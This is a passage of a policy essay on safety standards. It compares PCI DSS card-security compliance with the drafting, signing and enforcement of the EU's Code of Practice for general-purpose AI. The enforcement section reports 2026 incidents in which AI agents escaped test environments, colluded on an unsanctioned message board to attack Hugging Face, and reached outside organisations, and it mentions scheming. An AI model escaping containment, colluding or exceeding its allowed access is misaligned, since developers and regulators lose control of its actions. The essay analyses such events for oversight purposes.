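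Now suppose the shop ignores the standard. One assessor told Stevens and colleagues that fines run from $5,000 to $100,000 a month until the company fixes the problem. The brand charges these fines to the acquirer, which passes them on to the shop. If the shop keeps 4% of its $15 million in sales as profit, it earns $600,000 a year. A year of fines at the minimum would total $60,000, a tenth of that profit, and a year at the maximum would total twice the profit. If the acquirer closes the account, the shop loses nearly all its sales. The scans it skipped would have cost between $250 and $2,995 a year at the prices Rahaman and colleagues found for approved vendors, plus the larger cost of fixing whatever they turned up.

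A theft costs far more. In 2014 the restaurant chain P.F. Chang's learned that hackers had posted about 60,000 of its customers' card numbers online. MasterCard charged the chain's payment processor $1.93 million, made up of $1.72 million for fraud, $163,000 for costs such as replacing cards, and a $50,000 fee. The processor passed the bill to P.F. Chang's, which paid in order to keep accepting cards. MasterCard alone had charged about $32 for each number posted. At that rate, a theft of 20,000 numbers from the clothing shop would cost it about $640,000, more than its profit for a year.

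P.F. Chang's cyber insurer paid about $1.7 million of the chain's costs, but not MasterCard's charges. In 2016 a federal court in Arizona ruled that the policy did not cover those charges because the chain had accepted liability for them by contract. Contracts and insurance are both ways to get a standard adopted, but here they worked against each other, since the contract created a cost that the insurer would not cover.

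The shop's best response may be to stop handling card numbers and send customers to a payment company's page, which also means it has a much shorter questionnaire to fill in. Goodspeed (2018), in *Council CTO on Verizon's 2018 Payment Security Report*, quotes Troy Leach, then the Council's chief technology officer, advising companies to eliminate unnecessary storage of payment data. Getting shops to hold less card data may be the most useful thing PCI DSS has done, because thieves cannot steal numbers that a shop does not have, but compliance rates do not measure this effect.

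### Why it spread, and why merchants complain

PCI DSS spread without formal consensus because the card brands did not need the merchants' agreement. They controlled a network that few merchants could afford to leave, and they already had contracts with the acquirers, which had contracts with every merchant. The brands only had to persuade one another. Merchants also benefited, since one set of requirements is easier to follow than several. The brands had good reason to want the standard to work, because stolen cards cost their issuing banks money and make customers nervous about paying by card.

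The merchants had little say over who wrote the standard or how it was written, and many doubted its results, but they complied anyway. High uptake therefore doesn't show that the people who follow a standard accept the authority behind it.

At a US House of Representatives hearing in March 2009, Michael Jones, chief information officer of the craft chain Michaels, called the requirements expensive, confusing and ultimately subjective. David Hogan of the National Retail Federation saw the standard as a way to move risk from banks and card companies to shops. Retailers had long complained that they kept card numbers largely because banks asked for them when customers disputed a payment, and that the banks then blamed the shops for losing them.

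The card industry mainly replied that breaches happen to companies that fail to follow the standard. It partly gave way on storage in 2010, when Visa made clear that banks settling disputes must accept receipts with most of the card number hidden.

Other merchants fought the charges in court. After a 2010 intrusion at the shoe retailer Genesco, Visa charged the two banks that handled the retailer's payments more than $13 million, and the banks recovered the money from Genesco. Genesco sued Visa in 2013, arguing that the charges were unlawful penalties and that Visa had not shown the violations behind them. Visa argued that the charges recovered card issuers' losses under rules the banks had accepted. The case was settled, and Genesco reported a gain of about $9 million from the settlement.

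Small merchants have fewer options. The owners of Cisero's, a restaurant in Utah, said two forensic investigations had found no proof that anyone stole card data from their system. Their bank still took about $10,000 from their account to cover the card brands' fines and sued them for roughly $80,000 more.

Merchants have a reasonable complaint, although shifting costs to them can be good policy. A shop that leaves card numbers unprotected should pay for the damage, since otherwise banks and their customers do. But the card brands own the body that writes the rules, and they also decide whether a merchant broke them, set the charge and hear the acquirer's appeal. According to Goodspeed, the Council answers that a standards body plays no part in enforcement. That is formally true, but the Council's owners enforce compliance. An independent appeal on the facts and the amount would answer most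 of the complaint without weakening the standard.

No company in frontier AI holds the position that card brands hold in payments. The nearest equivalent is the few cloud companies that rent out the computers on which developers train and run their models. They could require a safety standard by contract, and a developer would find it hard to move. But Microsoft has a large stake in OpenAI, and Amazon and Google have invested in Anthropic. A card brand that cuts off a careless shop loses a tiny share of its business, while a cloud company that cut off a leading developer would lose a huge customer and damage its investment. Contracts would therefore be a weaker way to enforce a standard in AI unless the law backed them.

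### States that wrote card security into law

No federal law requires PCI DSS, but several states have adopted all or part of it.

| State | Year in force | What the law does |
|---|---|---|
| Minnesota | 2007 | Bans merchants from keeping security codes, PINs and full magnetic-stripe data after a payment. From 2008, violators that suffer a breach must repay the banks' costs. |
| Nevada | 2010 | Requires businesses that accept cards to comply with the current version of PCI DSS. Compliant businesses owe no damages for a breach unless they were grossly negligent or acted deliberately. |
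| Washington | 2010 | Makes processors and merchants with more than 6 million card transactions a year repay banks for replacing cards after a careless breach. Businesses with a PCI DSS assessment from the past year are exempt. |
| Ohio | 2018 | Gives companies a defence against lawsuits over data breaches if they follow a recognised security framework. PCI DSS counts only together with another framework. |
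| Connecticut | 2021 | Protects companies from punitive damages on similar terms. |

Rahaman and colleagues list Minnesota among the states whose laws refer to PCI DSS, but its statute copies one of the standard's rules without naming the standard. Minnesota's legislators decided exactly what they were banning, and the ban stays the same until they change it. Nevada's legislators gave that power to the Council, a private body owned by five card companies, by passing a law that follows whatever the Council publishes. When version 4.0 replaced the old standard, with its 64 new requirements, the legal duties of every Nevada shop that takes cards changed without a vote in the legislature.

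A law that follows the current version of a standard stays up to date, which a legislature would struggle to achieve itself. A middle course would give each new version legal effect only after a public official has reviewed it, much as the European Commission checks a harmonised standard before citing it.

Ohio's law works as an incentive, with no penalty for refusal. *NIST's Software UnStandards* (Choi, 2025) describes how the law relies on NIST's documents, and how commentators have come to hope that following them could settle whether a company took reasonable care. Ohio's legislators insisted on a second framework alongside PCI DSS, rightly treating the card standard as too narrow to count as reasonable security for a whole company. PCI DSS protects card data, so a shop could meet every requirement while leaving its employees' medical records exposed.

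### How many companies comply

Almost every merchant has a contract requiring PCI DSS, but measured compliance is much lower. The best-known series of compliance figures comes from Verizon's *2024 Payment Security Report*, which uses interim assessments carried out some months before a company's yearly one. Nearly all the companies had passed an earlier assessment, so the interim results show whether they kept their protections in place after the assessor left.

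| Year | Companies meeting every requirement at the interim check |
|---|---|
| 2016 | 55.4% |
| 2019 | 27.9% |
| 2020 | 43.4% |
| 2021 | 38.9% |
| 2022 | 32.4% |
| 2023 | 14.3% |

The fall to 14.3% is based on a small sample. Verizon reports that assessors checked 29,120 requirements in 2023 and 15,680 in 2022. Both totals are multiples of 448, which suggests 65 companies in 2023 and 35 in 2022. If so, 14.3% is about nine companies. Even if the sample were random, the true rate could be anywhere from about 8% to 25%, and it was not random, because the companies were customers of Verizon and five other assessment firms. Verizon acknowledges that its data are biased. It also sells help with compliance, so it gains when companies worry about their results.

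Full compliance is also a strict measure, because a single lapse counts as failure. On average, companies were missing only 4.5% of the required controls in 2023, a smaller share than in 2019. They did worst on regular security testing, which fewer than half had fully in place. Verizon attributes part of the fall in full compliance to the work of preparing for version 4.0, and its figures cover only the old version.

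These are mostly companies large enough for an on-site assessment. Smaller merchants rely on questionnaires and scans, and Rahaman and colleagues tested how good the scans are. They built a working online shop with 35 deliberate flaws, 29 of which a remote scanner could in principle detect, and ordered scans from six services. After each scan, they fixed only what the service required and asked for another, until the service certified the shop.

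| Scanning service | Price | Flaws found, out of 29 | Flaws left when it certified the shop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scanner 2 (approved) | $2,190 a year | 21 | 7 |
| Scanner 1 (approved) | $2,995 a year | 17 | 18 |
| Scanner 4 (approved) | $495 a year | 17 | 18 |
| Scanner 5 (approved) | $250 a year | 16 | 15 |
| Scanner 6 (not approved) | $59 a quarter | 16 | 20 |
| Scanner 3 (not approved) | $67 a month | 7 | 25 |

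Scanners 1 and 4 gave the same results because they ran on the same system, although one cost six times as much as the other. None of the six scanners found the planted SQL injection flaws, which are among the best-known web vulnerabilities. Some certified the shop even though they had detected a database open to the internet, which the Council's guidelines treat as an automatic failure.

Incentives help explain this. A shop's customers never see its scan, and the acquirer mostly wants the file to be complete, so the merchant has every reason to buy the cheapest pass, and a strict scanner may lose business. In Lerner and Tirole's model, by contrast, a weak applicant seeks a strict certifier because a lenient one would convince nobody. The Council told the researchers that it warns or removes poor scanners and keeps changing its own tests so that vendors cannot learn the answers. A frontier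 AI standard that let developers choose and pay their evaluators would create the same incentive and need the same kind of outside supervision.

Rahaman and colleagues then ran a gentler scan on 1,203 real websites that accept cards and found that 86% had at least one flaw that should have prevented certification. They assumed that the sites had passed their scans, because acquirers require it, but could not confirm this. The flaws ranged from minor to serious. The most common, on 63% of sites, was a missing check that scripts from elsewhere had not changed. More directly dangerous flaws were rarer. On 14% of sites, sensitive information could travel unencrypted, and 5% exposed a database port to the internet.

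### Problems that remain with perfect compliance

A company that follows every rule may still be insecure if the rules are poor. Stevens and colleagues audited three American standards line by line: PCI DSS version 3.2, the IRS's rules for protecting tax data, and one of the standards for electricity companies. They assumed that companies did exactly what the text required and nothing more. Four compliance experts told them that auditors do use such documents as checklists.

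They found 148 problems across the three standards. In PCI DSS, 29 of these were processes with important steps missing. In ten cases the standard demanded an action without saying how soon or how often. Its scope was another weakness. A company could pass with no protection outside the part of its network that handles cards, so an attacker could break into a neglected office computer and work towards the card data from there.

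The researchers asked the experts to judge 49 of the 148 problems. The experts confirmed 36 from their own experience, called ten plausible and rejected three. This is good evidence that the problems are real, but not of how much harm they cause. Only one of the experts, a member of the PCI standards council, assessed PCI DSS, and the researchers set the severity ratings themselves. *Above and Beyond* (Stevens, Kokulu and colleagues, 2022), a study of how organisations fill the gaps in compliance programmes, also found that many companies do more than the text requires.

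The audit led to one change in PCI DSS, but the researchers had trouble finding anyone whose job was to receive reports of problems with the standard. A compulsory standard needs a channel for such reports even more than voluntary ones like the CIS Benchmarks and the OWASP Top 10, which both have one.

### "No breached firm was compliant"

Defenders of PCI DSS have often answered its critics by saying that no breached company had been found compliant at the time of its breach, which sounds like strong evidence that the standard works. Ellen Richey, Visa's chief enterprise risk officer, said this in 2009, and Verizon made the same claim in 2015 about ten years of its own investigations.

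But few companies are fully compliant on a given day. If PCI DSS had no effect, thieves struck companies at random, and 14.3% of companies met every requirement, about 86 in every 100 breached companies would still be non-compliant. The chance that none of ten breached companies was compliant would be 0.857¹⁰, or 21%. A larger number of breaches with no compliant victims would be stronger evidence that PCI DSS works, but only if investigators judged breached companies by the same test as everyone else.

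The claim that no compliant company has been breached can hardly ever be proved false if a breach is enough to make people reopen the question of compliance. After a breach, investigators spend weeks looking for what went wrong, and in a standard with hundreds of requirements they will nearly always find something. A company that had no breach gets a shorter visit from an assessor it pays. Auditors certified the retailer Target in September 2013, two months before thieves began taking data on 40 million cards. Heartland Payment Systems, a card processor, was also certified when hackers broke in, and Visa removed it from the list of compliant companies in 2009, after the breach became public.

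A fair test of the standard would use only assessments made before any breach, with no later revisions. Researchers could then compare breach rates at companies that passed and similar companies that failed. If 10 in 1,000 companies that passed suffered a breach within a year, compared with 30 in 1,000 that failed, that would be serious evidence that the standard works, though the companies that passed might have been more careful and therefore safer anyway. Acquirers and card brands hold much of the data needed, since they receive compliance reports and are told about breaches.

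Washington's legislators understood that an assessment might be revoked after a breach, so their law treats an assessment from the year before the breach as valid and bars revocation. A merchant that passed therefore keeps its exemption.

The card brands have better evidence for a different measure. In October 2015 they began charging the cost of counterfeit-card fraud in American shops to whichever side, bank or merchant, had not adopted chip cards. Within about three years Visa reported that counterfeit fraud had fallen by more than 70% at merchants that had installed chip readers. Some fraud moved online, so total fraud fell by less. But Visa could measure one type of crime before and after the change, and merchants could not comply by filling in a form.

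After the first serious frontier AI accident, investigators will find some clause of the standard that the developer broke, and the standard's supporters will say that it would have worked if the developer had followed it. To test that claim, the standards body would have to collect each developer's assessment before a model's release, including the assessor's name and findings, and keep a copy that nobody could alter.

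## The EU Code of Practice for general-purpose AI

The EU's AI Act puts legal duties on companies that develop general-purpose AI models, such as the language models behind ChatGPT, whereas the card brands spread PCI DSS through contracts. A voluntary Code of Practice explains how to meet the Act's duties. Thirteen independent experts wrote the Code, and about a thousand participants could comment on the drafts. The Commission and the member states judged the Code adequate in August 2025.

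All developers of these models must document them, publish a summary of the training data and have a policy for obeying EU copyright law. Developers of models with "systemic risk" must also evaluate them, assess and reduce their risks, protect them from theft and report serious incidents. The Act presumes a model carries this risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The Code has chapters on transparency and copyright for all developers, and a Safety and Security chapter for the few whose models carry systemic risk.

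### How the AI Office chose the drafters

On 30 July 2024 the AI Office, the Commission department that enforces these rules, invited academics and other independent experts to apply to chair one of four working groups. The European AI Office's *Call for Expression of Interest* (2024) lists expertise, ability to do the job and independence as the selection criteria. The European Commission's *The kick-off Plenary for the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* adds geographical diversity and gender balance.

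The chairs included Yoshua Bengio, who shared computing's Turing Award for his work on deep learning, and Marietje Schaake, a former member of the European Parliament. One vice-chair, Marta Ziosi, co-wrote the study of frontier AI standards with Roberts, so its case for involving specialists comes partly from a specialist involved in the Code. According to Digital Watch's *Academics to shape EU GPAI Code of Practice*, three members of the European Parliament questioned the timing of the appointments and the leaders' international expertise.

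Outsiders could do little to check the drafters' independence. The published biographies list earlier jobs, including one vice-chair's time at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, but no shares, grants or consulting clients. BABL AI's *EU AI Office Seeks Stakeholders for Code of Practice* reports that the AI Office later said it might publish the CVs and declarations of interest of the chairs of a separate code on labelling AI-generated content.

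Everyone else took part through a "plenary" of nearly 1,000 developers, other companies, campaign groups, copyright holders and academics. They could comment on each draft in online meetings of the four working groups, or in writing within two weeks. The chairs then decided what to change. Participants had no vote, and the call set no cap on any interest group's share of the places. This makes the Code an expert-written standard, though one with far more consultation than most.

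### Three drafts and a final text

The chairs began with about 430 responses to a public consultation. CSIS's *The EU Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI* dates the first draft to 14 November 2024, and the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* gives the timetable for the next two drafts.

| Version | Date | Main features |
|---|---|---|
| First draft | 14 November 2024 | An outline with open questions, and six systemic risks ranging from cyberattacks to large-scale discrimination |
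| Second draft | 19 December 2024 | More detailed measures, with indicators for judging whether a company had carried them out |
| Third draft | 11 March 2025 | 18 commitments, 16 of them on safety and security, with discrimination now on a list of risks that developers need only consider |
| Final text | 10 July 2025 | Three separate chapters, with ten commitments on safety and security |

The final text requires developers of systemic-risk models to assess four risks in every case: loss of human control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

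The chairs worked quickly. After a two-week comment period on the first draft, they had three weeks to review the comments and publish the second. IAPP's *Looming challenges for the EU AI Act's Code of Practice* argued that such a tight timetable made the process as important as the content. The chairs finished about ten weeks after the Act's deadline of 2 May 2025. By then, CEN and CENELEC had not published any of their AI standards, though they had started work more than a year before the chairs did.

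The decision to move discrimination to the optional list drew the sharpest political reaction. In March 2025, several members of the European Parliament who had negotiated the Act protested that the drafters were making voluntary what legislators had meant to be compulsory. The chairs may have had good technical reasons, since laboratories can test a model's hacking skill more easily than its effect on hiring across a continent. But choosing which harms count as systemic is also a political decision, and the legislators who objected had no vote on it.

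### Outside evaluation, from draft to draft

One of the most disputed safety requirements was that outside evaluators test a model before its release. The Act leaves this open, since its preamble mentions "internal or independent external testing" as appropriate. In their first draft, the chairs went further and asked developers to ensure enough independent expert testing before release, by the AI Office or other qualified evaluators.

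Developers objected to the Code as it was being drafted. In February 2025, when the second draft was under discussion, Google's president of global affairs, Kent Walker, called the Code a step in the wrong direction and criticised third-party testing, among other things. The third draft, a month later, still required an outside assessment before release, but exempted models that a developer could show to be sufficiently safe. It also asked developers to give independent researchers access after release. Before the final version, a group of scientists that included Nobel laureates asked the Commission to keep outside testing mandatory.

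The final text keeps the requirement, with two exceptions. A developer needs no outside evaluator for a risk if the new model is "similarly safe or safer" than one it has already assessed. This test is fairly strict, because the new model must score no higher than the old one on short benchmarks for that risk, apart from a negligible margin of error. A developer is also exempt if it looks early for qualified evaluators, for example through a public call open for 20 working days, and finds none. It must then allow for the added uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

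The exceptions address two practical complaints: repeating every test for a minor update is wasteful, and qualified evaluators are scarce. The chairs published no log of which participant asked for which change, so any influence from Google or the scientists can only be inferred from the order of events. OWASP's editors left a much better record, settling hundreds of issues on GitHub after the dispute over their 2017 draft.

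The Code's requirement for outside evaluators was still incomplete a year after the Code came out. The European Commission's *Call for participants* (2026) invited experts to an online workshop, planned for 15 July 2026, on how independent and qualified these evaluators should be. That was less than three weeks before enforcement began. Until the AI Office settles this, a developer has considerable freedom to choose a friendly evaluator, much as shops could choose a cheap scanner for PCI DSS.

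The Code gives developers even more freedom over how much risk they may accept. Each company defines its own risk tiers, mostly by what a model can do, and explains in its safety framework why the remaining risk is acceptable. The AI Office can challenge the explanation, but the experts set no common limit. They avoided deciding for the public how much danger to tolerate and left the first decision to the companies that profit from the models.

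### Who had the chairs' ear

The AI Office invited model developers to separate workshops in each of the four drafting rounds, which gave them a channel to the chairs that other participants lacked. The European Commission's *First workshop for general-purpose AI model providers* (2024) says that developers could discuss the text directly with the chairs under the Chatham House rule, which lets people repeat what they heard but not who said it. The other participants received only high-level minutes. The first workshop took place on 23 October 2024, three weeks before the first draft. That draft drew on both the workshop and the consultation, according to The Internet of Things' *Commission publishes first draft of General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence Code of Practice*.

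Two campaign groups, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, argued in spring 2025 that large technology companies had "enjoyed structural advantages" and weakened the rules. The Commission denied that these companies had more access than others, but this is hard to reconcile with its own description of the workshops with developers as an addition to the working groups. Its more convincing defence of the workshops was that the Code is mainly addressed to developers. Drafters also need practical details, such as how long a test takes, from people who run the tests.

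The developers' extra access does not prove that they had more influence. Outside testing stayed in the text despite their objections, as did many copyright rules they disliked. But the number of safety commitments fell from 16 in the third draft to ten in the final one. Some of the commitments were merged, and outsiders cannot easily tell the mergers from concessions because the workshop discussions were private.

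The two groups also complained to the European Ombudsman, separately from the complaint about JTC 21, about the consultancies that supported the drafting. Kroet reports in *Conflicted consultants influencing EU's AI Code* that the Commission had given the contract to the French consultancy Wavestone, the Italian consultancy Intellera and the Centre for European Policy Studies, a Brussels think tank. Wavestone had announced in 2023 that it would help Microsoft bring its Copilot assistant into French companies, and it received a Microsoft partner award in 2024. Intellera belongs to Accenture, which earns substantial revenue from generative AI services. The Commission's tender ruled out contractors with conflicting interests that could harm their performance.

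How serious this was depends on what the contractors did. The AI Office's call described logistical support and help with consistency across the groups. The consultants' ties to Microsoft hardly mattered if they only booked meetings, but if they sorted and summarised hundreds of comments, they influenced what the chairs noticed, even without drafting any of the Code. The Ombudsman had criticised the Commission in 2020 for hiring the asset manager BlackRock to advise on banking rules in which the firm had a stake, so officials knew the danger. Naming each contractor's tasks and clients in advance would have taken little effort.

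### Did the experts exceed the law?

Developers complained mainly of burden and legal overreach. Joel Kaplan, Meta's head of global affairs, said in July 2025 that the Code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act. The rules on outside testing best support the charge of overreach, because the Act lets developers choose internal tests while the Code normally requires outside ones. Copyright holders, by contrast, criticised the drafts as too lenient and in conflict with copyright law.

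Formally, signing the Code is voluntary. Paul, Weiss' *EU Commission Publishes Its Code of Practice for General Purpose AI* quotes the Code's assurance that it guides companies in meeting their existing duties without adding new ones. But a company that doesn't sign has to persuade the AI Office that its own method is just as good, and officials will naturally compare that method with the Code. The experts' text can therefore become the standard even for companies that never accepted it.

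Schiff's worry about leaving AI rules to people whom voters cannot remove applies with some force to the Code's 13 appointed experts. The Act provides one check by requiring the AI Office and the AI Board, which is made up of member states' representatives, to assess whether the Code is adequate. But the AI Office is part of the Commission, which had appointed the chairs and organised the drafting, so the Commission was judging its own process. The national representatives were more independent but could only accept or reject the finished text.

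The call also described a further step, in which the Commission could give the Code "general validity" across the EU through a formal legal act. The August 2025 assessment did not take that step, so the Code remained voluntary. This weakens the complaint about overreach, but it also limits the Code's influence over companies that refuse to sign.

### What a signature buys

According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, signatories can show that they comply with the AI Act by adhering to the Code, with less paperwork and more legal certainty than other methods. *AI Office invites providers to sign the GPAI Code of Practice* (2025) adds that the Commission will focus on whether signatories adhere to the Code. The Act also requires the Commission to take commitments under a code into account when it sets a fine.

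Signing the code does not give a provider the presumption of conformity. European Parliament Research explains that only harmonised standards do, and the AI Office's call draws the same distinction. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026), a legal study of how the Act applies to AI agents, states otherwise. A signatory can offer its adherence as evidence of compliance, but the Commission can find that evidence insufficient. No harmonised standard for general-purpose models exists, and by October 2026 the Commission had not asked for one.

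Euronews' *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* (2025) reports on the first list of signatories, published on 1 August 2025, a day before the duties began to apply. The Commission's page has since shown 21 full signatories.

| Position | Companies | Reason or consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Signed everything | 21, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI | They show compliance through the Code. |
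| Signed only the Safety and Security chapter | xAI | It called the copyright rules overreach, and must show by other means that it meets the transparency and copyright duties. |
| Refused | Meta | It objected to legal uncertainty and to measures that it said went beyond the Act. |
| Not on the list | All Chinese developers, among others | The Act still applies if they offer models in the EU. |

Some companies signed the Code reluctantly. Google signed while warning that the Act and the Code could slow AI in Europe. Mistral signed although its chief executive had signed a letter from European companies asking for a two-year pause in the Act. Signing is therefore weak evidence of whether a company thinks the experts had the right to set the rules.

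The signatories also have a taskforce, chaired by the AI Office, to help them apply the Code consistently. The taskforce is a sensible place to settle what unclear clauses mean, but a company could also use it to gain through interpretation what it failed to gain in the drafting, as the valve maker's ally did with the boiler code. Having a public official as chair is a safeguard against this, and it would be stronger if the taskforce published each interpretation with its reasons.

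### Enforcement since August 2026

The Commission could not enforce the duties for the first year. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand information, evaluate models, restrict their sale and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). Models already on the market when the duties began have until August 2027 to comply, according to Portugal Global's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available*.

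The AI Office began with few staff. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reported that its evaluation unit had 36. By October, the AI safety unit had about 40, according to a New York Times article summarised in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026).

In July 2026 OpenAI's models escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (August 2026) found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had communicated on an unsanctioned message board, and that about 700 joined the attack. The Code already listed collusion between AI systems as a source of risk. Anthropic also disclosed that one of its models had reached the internet during tests and gained access to three outside organisations.

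Both companies had signed the Code a year earlier. Signing it did not prevent the incidents, though nobody knows how many others, if any, it prevented.

On 24 August the Commission's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information to developers of general-purpose models. The requests covered cybersecurity, safety and copyright, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents such developers, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that companies with systemic-risk models received extra questions on their safety duties. He infers that the office now expects developers to have signed the Code or to have met its three chapters in another way.

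In October the Commission disclosed requests to OpenAI and Anthropic about the summer's incidents. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), relaying Euronews, reports that the AI Office had found the documents the companies volunteered insufficient. It also quotes Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, as saying that the requests covered security, outside evaluation and monitoring. In November the Commission asked how many incidents had happened, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed, according to a spokesperson's answers summarised in Uuk's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (2026).

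By 6 December the Commission was preparing formal investigations that could open that month or in January, according to a Bloomberg report based on unnamed sources and cited in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). The Commission had not fined anyone, and publicly confirmed only that it had asked for information and was assessing the replies.

Lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers the incidents, according to Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026) and Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). The Act generally exempts research and testing before a model's release, and both escapes happened during tests. But Bloomberg's sources said the incidents could count as a failure to assess risk during internal research. The Code is consistent with this reading, because it asks developers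 to manage risk throughout a model's life. However, the Code is voluntary and cannot extend the law, so a court would have to decide from the Act itself. If the exemption applies, the most dangerous stage of a model's development may fall outside the rules.

### What the companies' documents can show

Signatories' conduct is easiest to compare with the Code on serious incidents, because the Code sets reporting deadlines. A signatory must make a first report on a serious cybersecurity breach within five days of learning that its model was involved. OpenAI told the AI Office about the Hugging Face break-in. In *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky*, Bastians and Herbosch (2026) consider that it was required to, but warn that similar incidents in future may not be reportable.

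A recent case illustrates their doubt. In September the Commission confirmed that OpenAI had filed no formal report on the later RubyGems incident, according to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*. The AI Office knew of the incident and was in contact with the company. The Act does not specify how serious an incident must be before it must be reported, so the lack of a report may or may not have been a breach.

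The written frameworks are harder to judge. *OpenAI aligns safety practices with EU AI Act's GPAI Code* (Daws, 2026) reports that in July 2026 OpenAI described how its safety and transparency work lines up with the Code, but this is the company's own account. Stelling and colleagues (2025) compared the Code's third draft with public documents from more than a dozen companies and found that existing practice matched many of the draft's safety measures. They did not assess whether any company complied, and a company's published promise to run a test is weaker evidence than a test it has carried out.

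Under the Code, developers give the AI Office their complete safety framework and a report on each model, including any outside evaluators' findings or a justification for having none. They publish summaries where needed to assess or reduce risk, leaving out trade secrets and details that would help an attacker. Outsiders can therefore check that a summary exists and covers the four main risks, but not that it is accurate.

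The AI Office can go beyond requests for information if it has the staff. In an open letter described in Uuk's November newsletter, The Future Society and other organisations pointed out that the most demanding duties rest on companies' own declarations. They asked the EU to build the capacity to verify these declarations, including figures on computing power and test results. For now, the evidence of the Code's uptake is mostly companies' own claims, which the requests for information are only starting to check. There is no evidence yet of how much the Code reduces harm.

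### Reputation, consultation or law?

The law was the main reason companies signed the Code. They signed within three weeks of the final text, when the law's duties were about to take effect, and several signed despite complaining about the content. They also knew that the Commission could have written common rules itself if the experts had failed or the AI Office had found their text inadequate. Companies that disliked the Code had reason to expect that rules written by officials alone would be no better.

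At the Seoul summit in May 2024, 16 companies, including Meta and xAI, signed voluntary commitments on frontier AI safety that no regulator could enforce. Meta later refused to sign the Code. The two are not fully comparable, because the Code also covers copyright, which was much of the dispute. But the contrast suggests that legal backing attracts some companies and repels others because it means someone will check whether they comply.

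The comment rounds probably made signing easier for undecided companies. They gave developers time to remove what they found unworkable, and gave campaigners a chance to defend outside testing. They did less to build trust, because campaign groups came away believing that the workshops had more influence than the plenary.

The experts' reputation won few signatures, but it made the text hard to dismiss. Nobody could credibly say that a group led by Bengio did not understand the technology, and because the chairs answered to no company, they could keep a requirement that Google had publicly attacked. The code also explained how developers could evaluate their models, which the Act requires without giving a method. CEN and CENELEC had no text covering these models.

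Under the AI Act, developers can rely on the Code only until a harmonised standard for their models is published. National members would vote on that standard, and could drop or tighten the requirement for outside evaluation that the 13 experts kept in the Code.

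## Judging a frontier AI safety standard

The EU's Code of Practice is one of several documents that could grow into a common safety standard for the most capable AI models. They are all harder to judge than the CIS Benchmarks or PCI DSS, because a handful of companies build these models and hold most of the evidence about them. METR studied how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic had a reasonable motive, which was to protect details that could help other AI developers go faster, but readers get METR's conclusions with little of the evidence behind them.

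Practice also changes within months. When OpenAI published its safety framework in December 2023, its newest public model was GPT-4. About a year later, Pistillo (2025) pointed out in *Towards Frontier Safety Policies 'Plus'* that the framework did not cover scheming, a model's covert pursuit of goals its users did not set, even though OpenAI's newer models had shown signs of it.

Severe failures may be rare, so years without one are weak evidence that a standard is good. Suppose a weak standard leaves a 2% chance of disaster each year and a better one leaves 1%. The chance of ten years without a disaster is then 82% under the weak standard and 90% under the better one. Someone who initially thought the two standards equally likely to be in force would be only about 53% sure, after ten such years, that it was the better one.

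Near misses are more common than accidents and so offer more to learn from, but few governments collect reports of them. The Beijing-based World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) assessed 24 countries from public information and found that fewer than 30% had relatively stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses.

### The candidates and their authors

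AI developers themselves write the most specific candidates for a frontier safety standard. *Safety Frameworks and Standards* (Ziosi, Gealy et al., 2025) compares the frontier safety frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Google DeepMind and Meta with international risk management standards. The frameworks set thresholds for dangerous capabilities and often provide for testing by outsiders, which the general standards rarely do. But they tend to leave out how the company defines risk, why it chose a threshold, and how a test result translates into the likelihood and severity of harm. The international standards cover those basics in abstract terms, and their committees did not have frontier AI in mind.

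A developer can rewrite its framework whenever it likes. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists new thresholds for automated AI research and for novel biological and chemical weapons among the changes to the company's Responsible Scaling Policy. Those changes may have been improvements, but nobody outside Anthropic had to agree to them. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's July models was low, but finds it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

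The Frontier Model Forum, an industry association, publishes reports on how its members test models and design their frameworks. Pistillo, of the evaluation company Apollo Research, suggests that the Forum could agree on a first list of "precursory capabilities", the simpler skills a model needs before it can do something dangerous. ISO or a national body would then turn the list into a formal standard. Like any consortium, the Forum is better placed to agree on shared vocabulary than to set limits on its own members.

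NIST's main contribution is the Generative AI Profile of July 2024, a companion to its AI Risk Management Framework. The draft listed 13 risks and more than 400 actions that developers could take. After a round of comments, NIST cut these to 12 risks and just over 200 actions. The profile is voluntary, but Texas law now gives companies a legal defence if they substantially follow it or a comparable recognised framework.

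ISO/IEC 42001 comes from the joint ISO and IEC committee on AI, and national standards bodies approved it by ballot. It describes how an organisation should manage AI by assigning responsibilities, assessing risks, keeping records and making improvements. Each organisation sets its own criteria for acceptable risk. ISO and IEC published the standard in December 2023. By May 2024 the EU's AI Office had indicated that it did not fully match the AI Act, according to *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence*, an article on the European draft that took its place. The Commission ruled it unsuitable for the Act's quality-management duty. It could still be useful to a company that wants to manage itself better, but it would be a poor guide to whether a model endangers the public.

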